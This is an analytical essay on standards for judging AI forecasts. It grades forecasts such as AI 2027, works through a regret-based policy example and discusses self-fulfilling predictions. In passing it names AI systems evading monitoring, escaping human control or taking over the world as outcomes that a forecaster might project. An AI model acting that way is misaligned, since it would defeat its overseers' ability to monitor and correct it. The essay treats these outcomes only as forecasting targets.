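A planner who has to put her own odds on a scenario needs a way to judge the reasoning behind it. Equations and long appendices don't show that the reasoning is sound, since an author can attach them to a story that doesn't depend on them. Three sources suggest better standards. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, edited *Principles of Forecasting* (2001), a handbook that condenses decades of studies into 139 rules. Muehlhauser (2017) recommends "reasoning transparency", which means writing so that readers can tell how much an analysis should change their minds. The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues makes eight recommendations specifically about AGI forecasts.

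Three of RAND's recommendations are about using forecasts. RAND advises officials to prepare for plausible, serious scenarios without first agreeing on exact probabilities, to decide in advance which signs would make them reconsider, and to ask how different policies would change the outcome. The other five are about producing better forecasts through a wider range of methods, independent tests of influential models, continuous evaluation of AI outside the companies that build it, faster monitoring, and better records inside those companies of how much AI research is done by AI.

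### Nine standards and what each prevents

None of the three sources gives exactly this list, but between them they support every item.

1. Define the target and the rule for deciding whether it has been reached. Otherwise two people can give dates decades apart without disagreeing about anything.
2. Make separate claims about what AI can do, who will use it and what that will do to society. This keeps a good argument about capability from passing as an argument about jobs.
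3. Mark each premise as measured, inferred or assumed. Readers may otherwise give a guess the same weight as a measurement.
4. Give probabilities, or at least a range of results. A claim that AI "could" cause mass unemployment is compatible with any outcome.
5. Change the inputs and publish what happens to the answer. In Cotra's Biological Anchors, the pace of algorithmic progress alone could move the date by a decade.
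6. Test the method on past data that did not go into it. A curve can fit the points it was drawn through and fail on all others.
7. Name near-term results that would count against the projection. Nobody should have to wait until 2100 to learn that a method doesn't work.
8. Keep a public record of revisions. When Paul Ehrlich gave his predicted famines an extra decade, someone who read only the later text could not have known.
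9. Disclose interests and let outsiders check the work. People who profit from a conclusion, or already believe it, are slow to look for errors in it.

In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but according to Sarma and colleagues they were 19% slower than without the tools. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason not to treat programmers' own estimates as measurements. Some forecasts of November 2026 relied on such estimates from Anthropic's staff.

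Muehlhauser lists more than a dozen kinds of support for a claim, ranging from a careful reading of studies the author is qualified to judge to a vague impression from conversations. In a report on insomnia, he guessed that a large trial might cost $20–50 million, but added that this was based on "vague memories of conversations" and might be wrong by a factor of ten. He doesn't recommend documenting every claim as thoroughly as possible. The charity evaluator GiveWell put 125 endnotes into one review of a malaria charity, which is more work than most analysts can take on. They can save effort by labelling the kind of support only for premises that the conclusion depends on.

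The dispute over CitriniResearch's memo about a collapse in 2028 would have been shorter with such labels. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the trading firm's reply, which argued that the collapse requires the owners of capital to spend none of their gains. Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* allowed one exception, that AI could cause a recession if the people and firms that lose from it are deeply in debt and have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence of such debts, but the memo assumes something similar, since its well-paid workers lose their jobs and default on part of a $13 trillion mortgage market. Much of the argument therefore depends on how much the exposed households owe, which researchers can measure.

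Anyone who uses a benchmark score in a forecast needs to know who paid for the benchmark and who had access to its problems. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that several forecasts use, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed to it had not been told, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

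The RAND study makes a similar disclosure. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the text, though the study assesses forecasts about those companies' progress. The researchers say they caught invented references and overstated claims in the drafts, and that each of them checked every citation. They still missed one mistake, the claim that a survey's date for full automation was later because it included deployment. Disclosure doesn't remove errors, but it helps readers decide where to look for them.

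Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about near-term indicators than a forecaster should be. They suggest watching for when AI automates more than half of AI research, but warn against "trip wires" that automatically trigger a policy, because AI has passed professional examinations and mastered difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy. Their advice is sensible for a government, whose best response will depend on circumstances, but a forecaster has to commit herself in advance because otherwise she can explain away any result.

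### An audit that went wrong

In 2007 Armstrong and Kesten Green used the forecasting principles to audit the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Their paper, *Global Warming: Forecasts by Scientists versus Scientific Forecasts*, graded the procedures described in one chapter of the panel's latest report. They found enough information to rate the panel on 89 of the 140 principles then on their list, and judged that it had violated 72. They concluded that claims that the Earth would warm were no more credible than claims that it would cool.

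The ten warmest years on record have all come since then. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 climate model projections made between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

Green and Armstrong graded a chapter that evaluates climate models, not the one with the projections. More seriously, they described the forecasts as scientists' opinions "transformed by mathematics". Climate scientists, including Gavin Schmidt of NASA, replied that the models rest on physical laws. Armstrong's principles came largely from research on forecasting in business and the social sciences, where nothing as reliable as the physics of heat constrains the forecasts.

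In 2008 Armstrong, Green and Willie Soon applied the principles to official forecasts of polar bear numbers. Steven Amstrup and colleagues, who had produced those forecasts, replied in 2009 that the principles were too ambiguous and subjective for a reliable audit. They were defending their own work, but the climate audit supports their criticism. Two people who disagree about global warming can easily disagree about whether a model is "too complex", and a count of violations weighs a missing reference the same as a fatal error. An auditor of AI forecasts should ask which failures would change the conclusion, and people with opposing views should grade the forecasts separately.

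### Three forecasts against the standards

The table applies the nine standards to Acemoglu's estimate of productivity gains, *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*. It grades each as first published, except in the rows on revisions and outside checks. Other graders might reasonably change some entries.

| Standard | Acemoglu's estimate | AI as Normal Technology | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined target | Mostly: a ten-year TFP gain, though AI's share of TFP is hard to observe | Weak: change over "decades", with no resolution criteria | Mostly: dated numbers, but also claims nobody can grade |
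| Capability, deployment and effects kept apart | Yes | Yes, its central idea | Partly: much research on capability, little on society |
| Premises marked | Yes, including the weakest | Partly | In the supplements, but not in the story |
| Probabilities or ranges | Several results, no probabilities | None | For key AI systems, but not for most events |
| Sensitivity tests | Yes, over a narrow range | None | Some, but one crucial number stayed fixed |
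| Test on past data | None | Historical examples, but no test | Weak: a critic ran the model backwards and exposed a bug |
| Near-term indicators | Few | Two testable predictions, without dates | Many |
| Record of revisions | No regular updates | Later essays that narrow the thesis | Regular updates and a self-assessment |
| Interests and outside checks | Journal review, and a formula anyone can recalculate | Public debate with opponents | Published code, in which outsiders found errors |

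*AI 2027* does well in more rows than *AI as Normal Technology*, but this doesn't make it more likely to be right. Its most important claim, that superintelligence follows automated coding within a year, depends on a speed-up of research that nobody had measured well. The story presents this claim as confidently as its forecast of next year's revenue, so a reader who skips the supplements can't tell which has better support. Printing a probability and the word "assumed" beside the claim would have helped readers much more than it hurt the story.

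A forecaster can meet a standard without achieving its purpose. The AI 2027 team published its later medians, but many readers missed them, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog suggested tracking the changing forecast on the front page. Another commenter described a dispute over whether the team should have submitted its work to a journal or public criticism was the peer review. Public critics found the bugs only after hundreds of thousands of people had visited the site.

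Acemoglu's estimate is the easiest of the three to check. Its main weakness is that the sensitivity test includes no case in which AI becomes much more capable than it was around 2023. Acemoglu could have turned the projection into a forecast by stating the probability that AI would improve so little.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates the stages between invention and social change more carefully than the others, but gives no numbers for any of them. Its later, conditional version would be testable if it gave the probability that a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, occurs by 2030, and the share of firms that will make serious use of AI by then if none does.

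### Whether the standards rule out unprecedented change

These standards favour whatever is easy to measure. Forecasters can test a method for predicting benchmark scores on last year's scores, but they have no past losses of human control over AI on which to test a method for predicting one. Rejecting every projection that fails a standard would leave only modest extensions of existing trends. Armstrong's handbook adds to the problem by advising forecasters to be conservative when they are very uncertain, which usually means predicting little change.

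The climate panel's 2007 report contains an example of this bias. It projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but openly stated that this range left out possible rapid changes in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists did not understand them well enough. A coastal planner who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have ignored a danger because nobody could yet calculate it.

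The objection is strongest against requiring every projection to pass a test on past data. Someone who expects unprecedented change can't supply that data, and should be allowed to say so. She can still define the change, identify her premises and name early signs that would count against her projection. For example, if she expects AI to escape human control, she can say how often she expects AI systems to be evading monitoring by the end of next year. The standards require her to show where evidence is missing, but they still allow her to make the projection.

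The philosopher Gregor Betz argues in *What's the Worst Case?* (2010) that scientists who can't justify probabilities should still report what is possible, and should distinguish outcomes they have shown to be possible from outcomes that nobody has ruled out. Scientists who report only the first kind will miss dangers such as fast-moving ice, but if they call everything "possible" until someone refutes it, the word will cover almost any story.

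This separation would help readers of economic models and scenarios about AI. Binder's calculations come close to showing that energy supply could double within weeks if robots did all the work. No one has shown in the same way that an AI could take over the world by the route in AI 2027, but no one has ruled it out either. Infinite economic output, which appears in some growth models, is impossible. None of these statements includes a probability, so a planner who reads "possible" as "likely" makes the mistake Nordmann found in debates about nanotechnology.

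Separating possible from probable outcomes lets a projection include unprecedented change. But governments can't prepare for every possible outcome, and the distinction doesn't establish how much they should spend preparing for such change.

### Choosing a plan without agreed probabilities

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a method for this problem, called *robust decision making*, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It starts with the plans, whereas analysts usually start by agreeing on how likely each future is and then choose the plan with the best average result. A computer works out how each plan would do in hundreds or thousands of futures with different assumptions. The analysts look for a plan that does reasonably well in nearly all of them, find the futures where it fails, improve it and test it again. They consider probabilities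 only after this, when they ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be to justify a different plan.

They compare plans by *regret*, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan for the same future. Suppose a state government is deciding how to prepare for job losses from AI. It could wait, retrain large numbers of workers now, or modernise its unemployment system and pass a law that raises benefits automatically if unemployment jumps. These invented figures combine what the state spends with the harm to workers, in billions of dollars.

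| Plan | Cost if few jobs disappear | Cost if many disappear | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Modernise the benefits system | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Retrain workers now | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If many jobs disappear, retraining is the cheapest plan at $6 billion. Waiting costs $20 billion in that future, so its regret is $14 billion. Modernising the system is never the cheapest plan, but it costs at most $2 billion more than the cheapest in any future.

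The state can now calculate how likely large job losses would have to be to change its choice. If their probability is p, waiting costs 20p on average and modernising costs (1 − p) + 8p, or 1 + 7p. Modernising is therefore better than waiting when p is above 1/13, or about 8%. Retraining always costs 6, so it becomes the best choice when 1 + 7p is greater than 6, or when p is above about 71%. An official who puts the chance at 15% and a colleague who puts it at 60% can therefore both support modernising without first agreeing on a number.

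The method doesn't entirely remove the need for probabilities. If the chance of large job losses were one in a thousand, waiting would cost $20 million on average and modernising about $1 billion. A rule based only on the largest regret would still recommend modernising. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about AI policy, where the possibility of a catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution. They add that precautions can do harm that is easy to overlook, for example through rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The calculation also can't include a future nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to read widely, even in science fiction, when choosing the futures.

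Plans that officials call robust may still fail in some scenarios. Sarma and colleagues recommend hiring technical experts and building the capacity to evaluate AI because these would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But they admit that many such preparations would not be ready in time if AGI arrived within a few years. A government that takes the forecasts of November 2026 seriously should start with whatever it can finish in months.

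### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasting is also difficult because people who act on a forecast can make it come true or prevent it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. Sarma and colleagues recount how this observation became a target. The American semiconductor industry based its technology roadmaps on it, and each company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts that AGI is near could work similarly, by attracting money and talented people to the companies trying to build it.

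A warning can have the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 40% chance of mass layoffs if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every ten percentage points in a published forecast prompt enough precautions to lower the chance by six. If the forecaster publishes q, the true chance becomes

p = 0.40 − 0.6q

If a forecaster publishes a 40% chance of some harm, people take precautions, the chance falls to 16%, and her forecast is much too high. If she publishes 25%, people take fewer precautions, the chance falls only to 25%, and her forecast is correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast that stays correct after publication exists as long as small changes in the forecast never cause jumps in the outcome. Finding that forecast is much harder because nobody knows how strongly readers will react.

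The example also shows how a Brier score can penalize a useful warning. The forecaster who publishes 40% prevents more layoffs than the one who publishes 25%, but gets a worse average score. Conditional forecasts avoid much of this problem. "There is a 40% chance of mass layoffs if the government does nothing" remains reasonable after the government acts, although nobody can then check it directly. RAND's advice to ask what would happen under different policies is useful for this reason too.

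The CitriniResearch memo seems to be a recent example of a story affecting the world it describes. It appeared on Sunday, February 22, 2026. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1%, a fund of software shares fell 4.8%, and DoorDash and American Express each fell more than 6.5%, according to Bloomberg's *Stocks Hit by AI-Disruption Fears as IBM Tumbles*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first such dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The best evidence of the memo's influence is that the companies it named did especially badly. The Edge Singapore reported that Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo all lost at least 4%.

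Several other things could have moved the same shares. Anthropic announced that day that Claude could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers, and IBM's shares fell 13%. Digital Today mentions a warning about the AI rally from the author Nassim Taleb. Investors were also reacting to new tariffs, announced after the Supreme Court struck down earlier ones. *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (Westbrook, 2026) reported that software shares had already lost more than 20% that year. *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) reports that a move away from American growth stocks began in late 2025. In April the software fund fell to its lowest level since November 2023, according to *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes 'Dashed on the Rocks'* (Bloomberg, 2026), so the decline clearly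 had causes besides what investors read that weekend.

Krugman thought the memo "may have played a role" and compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which he says caused thousands of Americans to panic. But the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, so the memo's influence may be exaggerated too. A fairer test of that influence would compare the companies the memo named with similar companies it left out.

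The memo probably contributed to the fall in some share prices on one Monday in 2026, but it isn't a documented case of a forecast changing its own outcome, because the outcome it described was unemployment and a market collapse in 2028. Lower share prices could make it harder for software companies to borrow and so hasten the wave of defaults the memo described, but there is no good evidence that this has happened. Moore's Law is a better example of a self-fulfilling forecast, because the industry wrote the prediction into its plans and kept to it for decades.
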